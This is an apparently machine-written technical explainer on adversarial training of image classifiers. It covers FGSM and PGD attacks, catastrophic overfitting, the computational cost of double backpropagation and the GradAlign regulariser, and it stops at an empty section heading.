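# Avoiding double backpropagation in robust training: output-based substitutes for gradient regularisation and the extra adversarial examples they need

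## Adversarial training and how its cost is counted

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks, most often image classifiers, resistant to small malicious changes in their input. An attacker can often make an ordinary classifier give the wrong answer by changing every pixel of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates new adversarial examples at every training step and trains the network on them. It has held up better than most of the alternatives, but it takes a lot of computation because producing each example requires extra runs through the network. Many researchers have therefore tried to achieve the same resistance with less computation, usually by combining a weaker attack with a regulariser, a term added to the training loss that keeps the network's behaviour smooth near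 each image. These regularisers differ a good deal in how much computation they need, and the natural comparison is with the computation needed for the attack they are meant to replace.

### The min-max objective

A classifier has weights θ. For an image x with correct label y, the loss ℓ(x, y; θ) measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and gradient descent nudges the weights so that the average loss over the training images falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an opponent inside this objective:

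min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E stands for the average over the data. The perturbation δ holds one number per pixel, and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. A common value of ε for small colour images is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

The inner maximisation is the attack. It holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that most increases the loss on the image. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even this worst loss is low. The formula is appealing because it covers every attack within the budget, including those not yet invented, since no permitted change can produce a large loss if the worst loss is small.

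The inner problem is hard to solve exactly because a deep network's loss is not a concave function of δ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the optimal perturbation is NP-hard, so in practice everyone approximates it. The search also has to be repeated for each image and each new setting of the weights. For a handful of test images, Mądry and colleagues started gradient-based searches from 100,000 random points within each image's perturbation budget. The maxima they found lay far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. One decent search therefore usually does about as well as many, though these results cannot rule out an isolated higher peak that gradient-based searches miss.

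Once the search has produced a perturbation δ, the outer step is ordinary training on x + δ, with δ held fixed while the weights are updated.

### One step, a random start, many steps

The standard attacks all use the input gradient ∇ₓℓ, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Backpropagation supplies it in the same way. The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014:

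δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ))

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness levels 120 and 60, and the budget lets each pixel change by up to 8 levels. The loss rises by 0.01 for each level added to the first pixel and falls by 0.03 for each level added to the second. The gradient's signs are (+, −), so FGSM moves the pixels to 128 and 52. If those slopes stay constant, the loss rises by 8 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.03 = 0.32. The second pixel affects the loss three times as much per level, but both move the full 8 levels because moving one less would not let the other move more.

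FGSM with a random start first draws a random perturbation η from within the budget and takes its step from there:

δ = Π[ η + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + η, y; θ)) ]

Here α is the step size and Π clips every entry to the range from −ε to ε. In the two-pixel image, let η be (−5, +2) and α be 10 levels. If the signs are still (+, −) at the shifted point, the result is (5, −8), which leaves the first pixel short of its limit of 8. If the first entry of η had been +3, the step would have taken it to 13 and Π would have clipped it to 8.

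Projected gradient descent with N steps (PGD-N) repeats the move with a smaller α and recomputes the gradient each time:

δₖ₊₁ = Π[ δₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x + δₖ, y; θ)) ], for k = 0, …, N − 1

The search starts from zero or from a random point. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-10 training, each step is a fifth of the budget, so ten steps can cross the whole permitted range, and the search can reverse direction when the slope changes sign along the way.

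### Counting in passes

A pass here means one forward and one backward run through the network for one batch of images. Standard training takes 1 pass per batch. FGSM training takes 2, one for the input gradient and one for the weight update, and a random start adds almost no compute. PGD-N training takes N + 1 passes, as Summers and Dinneen (2019) state in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, so PGD-10 takes 11. The common claim that PGD training is N times slower than standard training leaves out one pass. This hardly matters for long attacks, but it matters for PGD-2, which takes 3 passes rather than 2.

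Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed several methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, using one type of network and one type of graphics card. These included "free" adversarial training, which gets both gradients from a single backward run and so needs one pass per batch. An epoch, or one sweep through the training images, took 13.08 seconds for the free method, 25.36 for FGSM and 104.94 for PGD-7. The ratio of these times is 1 : 1.94 : 8.02, close to the 1 : 2 : 8 expected from counting passes.

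The timings match N + 1 more closely than they should, because an attack step doesn't need the whole backward run. At each layer, the backward run computes the gradient to pass to the layer below and, separately, the gradient for the layer's own weights. An attack step needs only the first. If the forward run and the two halves of the backward run take about the same time, an attack step should take two thirds of a pass, which puts PGD-7 at about 5.7 passes and PGD-10 at about 7.7. The timings show no such saving, presumably because the code computed the weight gradients at every attack step without using them. N + 1 is therefore a fair description of common practice, but somewhat too high for code that skips the weight gradients during the attack.

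Wall-clock time also depends on which computations can run in parallel. The steps of PGD must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the last. Two independent versions of an image can be processed in one larger batch, which takes less than twice as long as processing one version if the GPU has spare capacity. Memory is the other limit, and a count of passes does not measure it. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), a single-step method that starts its attack from stored information about earlier gradients took about 1.4 times as long as plain FGSM training on Tiny-ImageNet but used four times the memory, 18.57 gigabytes against 4.56.

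For similar methods, the number of passes is still a fairly good guide to training time. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, describes a single-step method that also runs the clean image through the network, for a total of three passes. Training took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods. That is 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, close to the ratio of 1.5 expected from the number of passes.

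### Two kinds of overfitting

Researchers measure robustness as accuracy under attack, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is. Two strong attacks are common in this literature, PGD-50-10 and AutoAttack. PGD-50-10 runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and an image counts as a success only if the network classifies it correctly after every attempt. AutoAttack is a standard ensemble of four attacks: two refined versions of PGD, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and a random search that uses no gradients. Accuracy is usually slightly lower under AutoAttack. For one set of networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with random-start FGSM, it was 45.10% under PGD-50-10 and 42.80% under AutoAttack. Neither test counts towards the training cost, since both run on the finished network.

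FGSM training takes two passes instead of eleven, but it can fail in a way that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this failure in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, which they trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. For more than twenty epochs, the loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which is about what such networks score on unaltered images. The network had changed so that the FGSM step no longer produced harmful perturbations, but an attacker who took several smaller steps could still defeat it every time.

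The training loss does not reveal the collapse. Pan retrained a network of the same kind, saved its weights every 25 batches and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, a fraction of an epoch, during which accuracy on clean images rose. He then moved the weights in a straight line from a robust average of recent weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69 to 77%. Gradient descent on that loss therefore does almost nothing to reverse the collapse. Even a short iterative test can miss it. One network had 86% accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps when PGD-10 was already breaking it.

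Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting and develops much more slowly. Late in adversarial training, robustness falls on test images while it holds steady or improves on training images, even with iterative attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, citing Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, distinguish the two failures by this gap between training and test images. After catastrophic overfitting, robustness is low on both. A PGD check on a few training images is therefore enough to catch catastrophic overfitting, and Wong and colleagues use such a check to decide when to stop training, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on images held out from training.

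Preventing catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in robustness, does not necessarily prevent the slower decline, so evidence that a regulariser stops one is not evidence that it stops the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks for between 30 and 250 epochs with their own regulariser against catastrophic overfitting. They saw no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, but longer training still made test robustness slightly worse.

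### Why a straight loss makes one step enough

FGSM reads the slope at the image itself and assumes that it holds as far as the edge of the budget. Suppose this is true, so that the input gradient is the same vector g everywhere within the budget. Then

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

for an image with d pixels. Each term involves a single pixel. The largest value that gᵢδᵢ can take is ε|gᵢ|, and it takes that value when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Choosing every pixel this way gives exactly the FGSM perturbation, and no other permitted perturbation raises the loss further. PGD could take a thousand steps and find nothing better. In the two-pixel example the four corners of the permitted square change the loss by +0.32, +0.16, −0.16 and −0.32, and FGSM picks the first of them.

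The loss does not have to be fully linear for FGSM to find the worst perturbation. If the slopes vary in size but each keeps its sign throughout the permitted region, the same corner still gives the highest loss. FGSM fails when the loss is so curved that the slopes change sign inside the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion track this with gradient alignment, the cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy. It equals 1 for a locally linear loss and is near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. In the run that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

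In the same study, even a network with a single layer of four filters collapsed. One filter had become an edge detector of a type that strongly amplifies pixel noise, and setting it to zero brought alignment from 0.08 back up to 0.71. The study could not trace the damage to particular filters in deep networks.

The linear approximation also explains the effect of a random start. Wong and colleagues had suggested that it helps by showing the network a wider variety of perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD perturbation to the corners of the permitted region, which removes that variety, and robustness stayed at about 50%. They argue instead that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance because its error grows roughly as the square of the length. At a budget of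 8/255 and the recommended step size, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step and no randomness reached 45.35% under PGD-50-10, against 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with the full step, all with early stopping. At that budget, the shorter length therefore seems to explain the benefit of the random start. The method is limited, however, because a network trained only on shortened perturbations never trains against full-length ones.

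The harm from ignoring curvature becomes clear when the perturbation budget doubles. The table lists the number of passes and the accuracy under PGD-50-10 for each form of adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained the networks on CIFAR-10 without early stopping, and the accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Training method | Passes per batch | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
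|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0.00% | – |
| FGSM | 2 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 11 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, PGD-2 uses three passes and comes within two percentage points of the ten-step attack, which uses eleven, so a regulariser that needs more computation than PGD-2 is hard to justify. At 16/255, the attacks with fewer steps fail. The PGD-2 figure is an average over runs that vary widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and only the ten-step attack gives dependable results.

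If a regulariser kept the loss nearly linear around each image, a single attack step could replace ten. The direct way to do this is to penalise changes in the input gradient, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion do with GradAlign. But training on such a penalty means differentiating through a gradient, known as double backpropagation, which adds heavy computation. They end their paper hoping for a substitute that avoids it. Such a substitute would have to keep the loss smooth without using more computation than an iterative attack. FGSM takes two passes and PGD-10 takes eleven, which leaves at most nine extra passes, or fewer if a shorter attack would be enough.

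## Double backpropagation: what it computes and why it is expensive

The simplest form of gradient regularisation penalises the size of the input gradient, so that training makes the loss flat near each image as well as low. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, proposed this under the name double backpropagation. They had no attacker in mind. They wanted networks to do better on images outside the training set, and their 1992 paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, argues that small changes in the input should therefore leave the output unchanged. In the notation used so far, the training objective for one image becomes

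ℓ(x, y; θ) + λR(θ), where R(θ) = ‖∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ)‖² = g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²

Here g stands for the input gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Double backpropagation did not spread at first. According to Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Disciminative Models*, Drucker and Le Cun could test it only on networks with two hidden layers, because hardware was slow and they had no software to do the differentiation. Varga and colleagues tried it on modern networks with 200 training images per class. It raised accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 97.39% to 97.89%, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

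### Revival as a defence

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used the penalty as a defence. If the loss hardly responds to the pixels, an attacker who can change each pixel only slightly gains little. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and two other sets of digits and letters, and compared the penalty with adversarial training on FGSM examples. The penalised networks were robust to adversarial examples made for other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better for perturbations up to the size used in training, and the penalty generally did better for larger ones. However, the penalised networks looked vulnerable when the attacker computed FGSM perturbations on the penalised network itself. On house numbers, combining the two defences worked best against that kind of attack.

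Successful attacks on penalised networks also often turned one digit into a plausible picture of another. In a pilot study, eleven people looked at altered MNIST digits that networks had misclassified. They chose the attacker's intended label as the most plausible one for 16.4% of images made against the penalised network and 2.0% of those made against an undefended one. This hints that the attacker had to make visible changes to fool the penalised network, but the study was small.

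These results are now mainly of historical interest because all of the accuracy figures come from single-step attacks, and catastrophic overfitting shows that good accuracy against such attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran iterative attacks, but they used the resulting images in the human study instead of reporting accuracy.

The penalty also faced an objection in principle, which *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats from earlier work. The penalty limits the response to infinitesimal changes, so it constrains the network only very close to the training images, while an attacker moves a finite distance. A network could satisfy it by learning a staircase function that is flat at every training image and jumps in between. Varga and colleagues looked for such staircases by fitting a network to 100 noisy points on a sine curve with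 a closely related penalty. The network could have learned a staircase, but training made it smoother everywhere, and its error fell to about a tenth. This result answers the objection reasonably well for average error but less well for robustness, because an attacker looks for the worst point near an image and a few remaining steep places may be enough.

### The gradient of a gradient

To train on R, gradient descent needs its derivative with respect to every weight. R is a sum of squares, so the chain rule gives, for weight θⱼ,

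∂R/∂θⱼ = Σᵢ 2gᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ = 2 Σᵢ (∂²ℓ/∂θⱼ∂xᵢ) · gᵢ

The second step only replaces gᵢ by its definition, ∂ℓ/∂xᵢ. Let M be the matrix of these mixed second derivatives, with one row per weight and one column per input number. Each entry measures how much the slope along one input changes when one weight changes. Then

∇_θ R = 2Mg

M is far too large to write down. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). For a single image, M therefore has about 34 billion entries, which take up 135 gigabytes at four bytes each.

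Fortunately, training needs only the product Mg. Let v be a fixed list of numbers equal to the current values of g, and define

s(θ) = v₁g₁(θ) + v₂g₂(θ) + … + v_d g_d(θ)

The derivative of s with respect to θⱼ is Σᵢ vᵢ · ∂gᵢ/∂θⱼ, which is the j-th entry of Mv. Since s is a single number, one application of backpropagation gives its derivatives with respect to all the weights, without forming M. The only unusual requirement is that the software must be able to differentiate the calculation of g, which is itself a backward run. The same method works for other matrices of second derivatives. According to *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), computing the full matrix for a function of n inputs takes on the order of n times as much computation as the function itself, while computing the matrix's product with one vector takes only a fixed multiple.

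Other penalties on the input gradient change only the vector that M multiplies. The L1 norm, |g₁| + … + |g_d|, has the derivative M · sign(g). It suits a per-pixel budget ε particularly well, because FGSM can raise a linear loss by exactly ε times this norm. The product Mg is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the image moves along g, so finite differences of that gradient between nearby images can approximate it.

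### An example with one weight

Take a classifier with one weight w, one input x and the label y = 1, and use the logistic loss ℓ = log(1 + e^(−wx)). Let w = 2 and x = 0.5. Then wx = 1, and the model assigns the correct label a probability of p = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.7311. The input gradient and the penalty are

g = (p − 1) · w = −0.2689 × 2 = −0.538

R = g² = 0.289

The weight affects g in two ways, as the factor w and through p. The product rule gives

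dg/dw = (p − 1) + w · x · p(1 − p) = −0.2689 + 0.1966 = −0.0723

dR/dw = 2g · dg/dw = 2 × (−0.5379) × (−0.0723) = 0.078

A direct calculation confirms this, since raising w to 2.01 raises R from 0.2893 to 0.2901. The derivative of the loss is (p − 1) · x = −0.134, so training on the loss alone would increase w. With λ = 1, the derivative of the penalty cancels a little over half of the derivative of the loss.

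The weight has two opposing effects on R. The factor w contributes +0.289 to dR/dw, because a larger weight passes on a larger gradient. The change in p contributes −0.212, because a more confident model has less loss left to reduce. Above about w = 2.56, the second effect is larger, so the penalty increases the weight instead of decreasing it.

Real networks behave similarly. Varga and colleagues show that for any classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is the error vector p − y multiplied by the derivatives of the logits, the network's raw class scores. As the network becomes confident about its training images, p − y approaches zero and so does the penalty, even if the logits still change steeply with the input. They found that λ therefore needs careful tuning, and that penalties on the logits are less sensitive to the choice of λ.

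### Four runs through the network

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) works out the procedure for general layered networks. It starts from an idea that goes back to Drucker and Le Cun, that the forward and backward passes together form a network twice as deep, with the image as input and R as output. Training on R is ordinary backpropagation through this longer network.

A training step therefore takes four runs. The first goes forward from the image to the loss. The second goes backward from the loss to the image and produces g. In ordinary training the software can discard each layer's gradient after using it, but here it must keep these gradients and a record of how it computed them. The third run starts at the image with the vector 2g and retraces the second run in reverse, towards the output. It collects the direct effect of each weight on g, which is +0.289 in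 the example.

The fourth run is necessary because the second one used values from the first. The slope of each activation function depends on its input, and the error p − y depends on the network's output. The weights affect both the slopes and the error, so the calculation has to continue back through the original forward run, from the output to the first layer, and this supplies the −0.212.

The table lists the work for a network with L layers. The first column of numbers is Etmann's count, which covers only the operations that carry a signal through a layer's weights. The second column is derived from his formulas and also includes the products that form the weight gradients.

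| Run | Operations through the weights | Weight-gradient products | Tensors per layer that later runs need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forward | L | 0 | layer input, value before the activation |
| 2. Back to the image | L | 0 | gradients before and after the activation |
| 3. Back through run 2 | L | L | one further gradient |
| 4. Back through run 1 | L − 1 | L | none |
| Total | 4L − 1 | 2L | five |

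Ordinary training takes 2L − 1 operations through the weights and L weight-gradient products. For 18 layers, the penalty almost exactly doubles the total, from 53 operations to 107. Computing the gradient of the ordinary loss as well adds almost nothing, because the fourth run can include it. If the penalty applies to a quantity other than the gradient of the loss, this saving is lost, and Etmann's count of operations through the weights rises from 4L − 1 to 5L − 2.

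Memory use also rises, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of whatever it differentiates, and here it differentiates two runs instead of one. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes this record as a "tape" that the software writes during the forward run and reads during the backward run. By the count above, which actual programs may exceed, ordinary training keeps two tensors per layer and can free them as soon as the backward run reaches that layer. Double backpropagation keeps up to five, and it cannot free the first two until the fourth run. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, need only three, because the other two are used to calculate the curvature of the activation function and ReLU has none.

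The software can store fewer intermediate results by recomputing them when needed, a technique called checkpointing, but this takes more time. Filling the GPU's memory also slows training, because the user must then split the batch.

### The cheap gradient principle, applied twice

The factor of two fits a general result about the cost of derivatives. A function of n inputs has n partial derivatives, and the obvious way to estimate them is to change one input at a time, which takes n + 1 evaluations. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, explains why this is unnecessary: backpropagation computes the whole gradient exactly, for the price of the function times a constant that does not depend on n. Researchers call this the cheap gradient principle. In symbols,

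cost(∇f) ≤ ω · cost(f)

Estimates of ω vary with the counting method. The documentation for the differentiation library *DiffSharp* (2015) gives a typical value of at most 3, and its benchmark came close to 2 for large inputs. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about 4 to 5. For the layered network above, ω is 3, since ordinary training takes about 3L operations and the forward run takes L.

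The penalty R is itself a function, and evaluating it requires a gradient. Its cost is therefore up to ω times that of the loss. Training needs the gradient of R, which costs up to ω times as much again:

cost(∇_θ R) ≤ ω · cost(R) ≤ ω² · cost(ℓ)

An ordinary training step takes up to ω · cost(ℓ) operations, so the bound allows a slowdown by a factor of ω, or three to five on these estimates. The actual slowdown is smaller because the first gradient is taken only with respect to the image, which avoids the weight-gradient products. Evaluating R therefore takes two runs, or about 2L operations. Differentiating it triples that to 6L, twice the 3L of ordinary training. This ratio does not depend on the number of pixels or weights. A penalty on second derivatives would multiply the number of operations again.

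### Penalties on every output

Penalties that cover every output of the network separately require much more computation. The derivatives of all C class outputs with respect to the image form a matrix, the Jacobian, and some defences penalise the sum of its squared entries. Backpropagation produces one row of the Jacobian at a time, so the second, third and fourth runs must be repeated for each class. Etmann counts L + C(3L − 1) operations through the weights for a network with L layers. With 18 layers, that is 548 operations for ten classes and 5,318 for a hundred.

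He found that double backpropagation can take fewer operations in networks with piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU. In these networks, the fourth run is linear in the signal it carries, so the signals for all classes can be added together and run once instead of separately. This reduces the count to 2CL + 2L − 1, which is 395 operations for ten classes (a 28% reduction) and 3,635 for a hundred (32%). The reduction approaches a third as the number of classes grows. Memory use stays at about the level of a single double backpropagation. The count for Drucker and Le Cun's penalty doesn't change, because the penalty involves only one gradient and both formulas give 4L − 1 when C = 1.

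Random sampling saves far more computation. Varga and colleagues multiply the logits by random numbers and penalise the input gradient of their sum. On average, this penalty equals the one on the full Jacobian, but it needs only one set of runs for any number of classes. On their small version of MNIST, the sampled penalty reached 97.79% accuracy, against 97.76% for the full penalty.

### Jumps in the loss surface of ReLU networks

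ReLU reduces the computation that double backpropagation needs, but it also makes the penalty harder to minimise. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the image. Their slopes jump at the borders between regions, so a small change in a weight can move a border across a training image and make the penalty on that image jump.

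Etmann examined this in a very small network trained to imitate a sine curve. He varied a single weight and plotted the derivative of the penalty. The derivative had clear jumps for one training point. When averaged over a batch of 256 points, it had many small jumps close together and looked almost smooth. He concluded that training in batches largely removes the problem.

Later evidence from a much larger network is less reassuring. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) started with a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network) already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They made one version with ReLU and others with smooth activation functions, including GELU, and trained each with an L1 penalty on the input gradient. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.00% with GELU but only 6.82% with ReLU, and the ReLU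 network's accuracy on unaltered images fell to 16.94%. The choice of activation hardly mattered for adversarial training with PGD-3, which gave 31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GELU.

Averaging over a batch probably fails to help because it smooths the penalty without correcting its derivative. A staircase has zero slope everywhere except at the jumps. Averaging many staggered staircases gives something close to a ramp, but backpropagation still returns zero because it averages the slopes between the jumps. In Etmann's example, when he penalised the slope of the network's output, the derivative with respect to a bias (a constant that a layer adds) was zero everywhere, although changing the bias did change the penalty. When the penalty is on the gradient of the loss, the derivative misses somewhat less of the change, because p − y varies smoothly with the weights. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues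 also attribute the problem to the missing derivatives, though they did not isolate the mechanism.

Some of the penalty's poor reputation may therefore be due to ReLU. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used a Swin Transformer, an image network with smooth activations, and reached 51.58% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 without training on adversarial examples. PGD-3 training reached 56.12%. Their method needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a low initial learning rate. The gap was 0.42 percentage points at a budget of 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255. This roughly fits the old objection that a penalty on infinitesimal changes should be less effective against larger perturbations. However, the adversarially trained network was trained for 4/255, which may have lowered its accuracy at the smaller budgets.

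### Measured slowdowns

Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the penalty made each batch take slightly more than twice as long. Their adversarial training took nearly three times as long as ordinary training, because it used both the clean and the FGSM version of each image. They also warned that training with the penalty might need more batches to converge.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues provide the most careful timings, measured on the Swin Transformer with eight graphics cards. A batch took 0.749 seconds in standard training, 1.848 with the gradient penalty and 2.943 with PGD-3. The penalty therefore took 2.47 times as long as standard training, and PGD-3 took 3.93 times as long, close to the N + 1 = 4 passes expected. They count five single runs for the penalty and two for standard training, so the penalty takes 2.5 passes, somewhat more than the two obtained by counting operations.

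Other figures come from less similar settings. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) reports that a gradient penalty can easily make training take about 50% longer, but it compares the penalty with another way of constraining the network, and its models generate data instead of classifying images. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, give a factor of about four for penalties on the curvature of the loss, which involve a further derivative.

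A plain gradient penalty thus slows training less than the common description of double backpropagation as several times slower suggests. At 2 to 2.5 passes, it takes about as long as FGSM training and less time than PGD-2. Combining the penalty with an attack takes longer. Suppose each step penalises the input gradient at the clean image, reuses that gradient for FGSM and then trains on the adversarial example. The penalty takes about 6L operations and the adversarial example another 3L, which makes three passes by the operation count and about 3.5 by the timings on the Swin Transformer. PGD-2 takes three passes, or about 7L operations in code that skips the weight gradients during the attack. Even the simplest gradient penalty therefore removes FGSM's entire speed advantage over PGD-2, and GradAlign, which compares input gradients at two points, takes still more computation.

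## GradAlign: aligning input gradients to stabilise single-step training

GradAlign is a regulariser that keeps the input gradient pointing in nearly the same direction throughout the perturbation budget, so that FGSM's single step remains a good attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed it in 2020 as an addition to FGSM training. For an image x with label y, it compares the input gradients at x and at a randomly perturbed copy, x + η:

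Ω = 1 − cos(g, h), where g = ∇ₓ ℓ(x, y; θ) and h = ∇ₓ ℓ(x + η, y; θ)

Each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε. The cosine is the gradient alignment introduced earlier, so Ω is 0 when the two gradients are parallel and 1 when they are at right angles. The full objective for one image is

ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) + λΩ, where δ = ε · sign(g)

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the penalty did little for robustness without FGSM examples in the first term. In a linear classifier with two classes, for example, the input gradient has the same direction everywhere, so Ω is zero, but the slopes can still be steep enough for a small perturbation to change the prediction. GradAlign only makes FGSM accurate, and the network becomes robust by training on the examples that FGSM then finds.

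### Direction without size

In the earlier two-pixel image, g = (0.01, −0.03). If h = (0.02, −0.06), the slopes have doubled, but FGSM moves each pixel in the same direction at both points, and Ω = 0. If h = (0.03, 0.01), the gradient has kept its length but turned by 90 degrees, so Ω = 1, and FGSM now raises the second pixel instead of lowering it. The squared distance ‖g − h‖² separates the two cases less clearly, at 0.001 for the harmless doubling and 0.002 for the turn.

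CURE, a curvature penalty that Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2019, uses this squared distance, with the second gradient taken at the FGSM point. Like Drucker and Le Cun's penalty, it shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If g and h both shrink to a tenth of their length, these two penalties fall to a hundredth of their value, while Ω stays the same.

For a smooth network, Ω can be written in terms of curvature. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Then h ≈ g + Hη, and for small η

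Ω ≈ ‖(Hη)⊥‖² / (2‖g‖²)

where ⊥ marks the part of Hη at right angles to g. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, prove the corresponding formula for a related measure, which compares the gradients before and after the attack step. Ω ignores curvature that only lengthens or shortens the gradient, and it measures the rest relative to the gradient's size.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion combined FGSM training with each of the three penalties on CIFAR-10. They tuned λ separately for each penalty and budget, and averaged the results over five runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD-50-10.

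| Penalty added to FGSM training | Clean accuracy, 8/255 | Robust accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 16/255 | Robust accuracy, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient norm | 77.47% | 46.69% | 56.44% | 13.64% |
| CURE | 80.20% | 47.25% | 62.39% | 25.38% |
| GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |

At 8/255 all three penalties prevent catastrophic overfitting, and the choice between them hardly matters. At 16/255 the gradient norm penalty becomes unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points between runs. GradAlign is 3.5 points more robust than CURE but 3.9 points less accurate on clean images, so part of its lead may come from trading clean accuracy for robustness. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the lead to the fact that GradAlign does not depend on gradient size. The two methods also take the second gradient at different points, but this probably does not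 explain the lead, since GradAlign worked about equally well with the FGSM point as with a random one.

GradAlign is also fairly easy to tune. Between the two budgets, the best λ rose from 700 to 20,000 for CURE but only from 0.2 to 2 for GradAlign. At 16/255, any value from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy, but some runs collapsed at smaller values. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion picked the best λ on the test sets, which may make the reported accuracies slightly too high.

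### How noise can turn a gradient

An untrained network already has high gradient alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0.85 for an untrained ResNet-18. They also proved that, for a very wide single-layer convolutional network with random weights, alignment is at least 0.5, and close to 1 when the budget is small compared with the brightness of the image. FGSM therefore works well at the start of training, and something the network learns later must make it fail.

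Their four-filter network, which collapsed around epoch 6 at a budget of 10/255, shows how this can happen. Consider an even simpler network with a single filter, followed by ReLU and one output weight for each patch of the image. A patch contributes to the input gradient only if the filter's response to it is positive. If the output weights are all equal, the cosine depends only on the number of active patches:

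cos(g, h) = n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy)

Suppose an ordinary filter responds positively to 50 of 100 patches in the clean image and 50 in the noisy one, with 48 patches in common. The cosine is then 48/50 = 0.96. The edge detector in the four-filter network had mostly negative responses on clean images, but noise pushed nearly half of them above zero. If 2 patches are active before the noise and 50 after it, with 1 in common, the cosine is 1/√(2 × 50) = 0.1. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured about the same alignment in the collapsed network.

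Setting that filter to zero restored most of the alignment, but they did not report whether it also restored robustness. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* and found a similar filter after plain FGSM training but none after training with GradAlign.

The formula also shows a weakness of the penalty. The filter's own weights do not appear in it and affect the cosine only when a patch switches on or off. Backpropagation does not account for these jumps, as with other gradient penalties on ReLU networks, so it would return a zero derivative for the filter, and only the output weights would receive a useful signal. However, in networks with several filters, the angles between filters also affect the cosine, and GradAlign evidently gets enough signal to work in a ResNet-18 with ReLU.

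### Results at larger budgets

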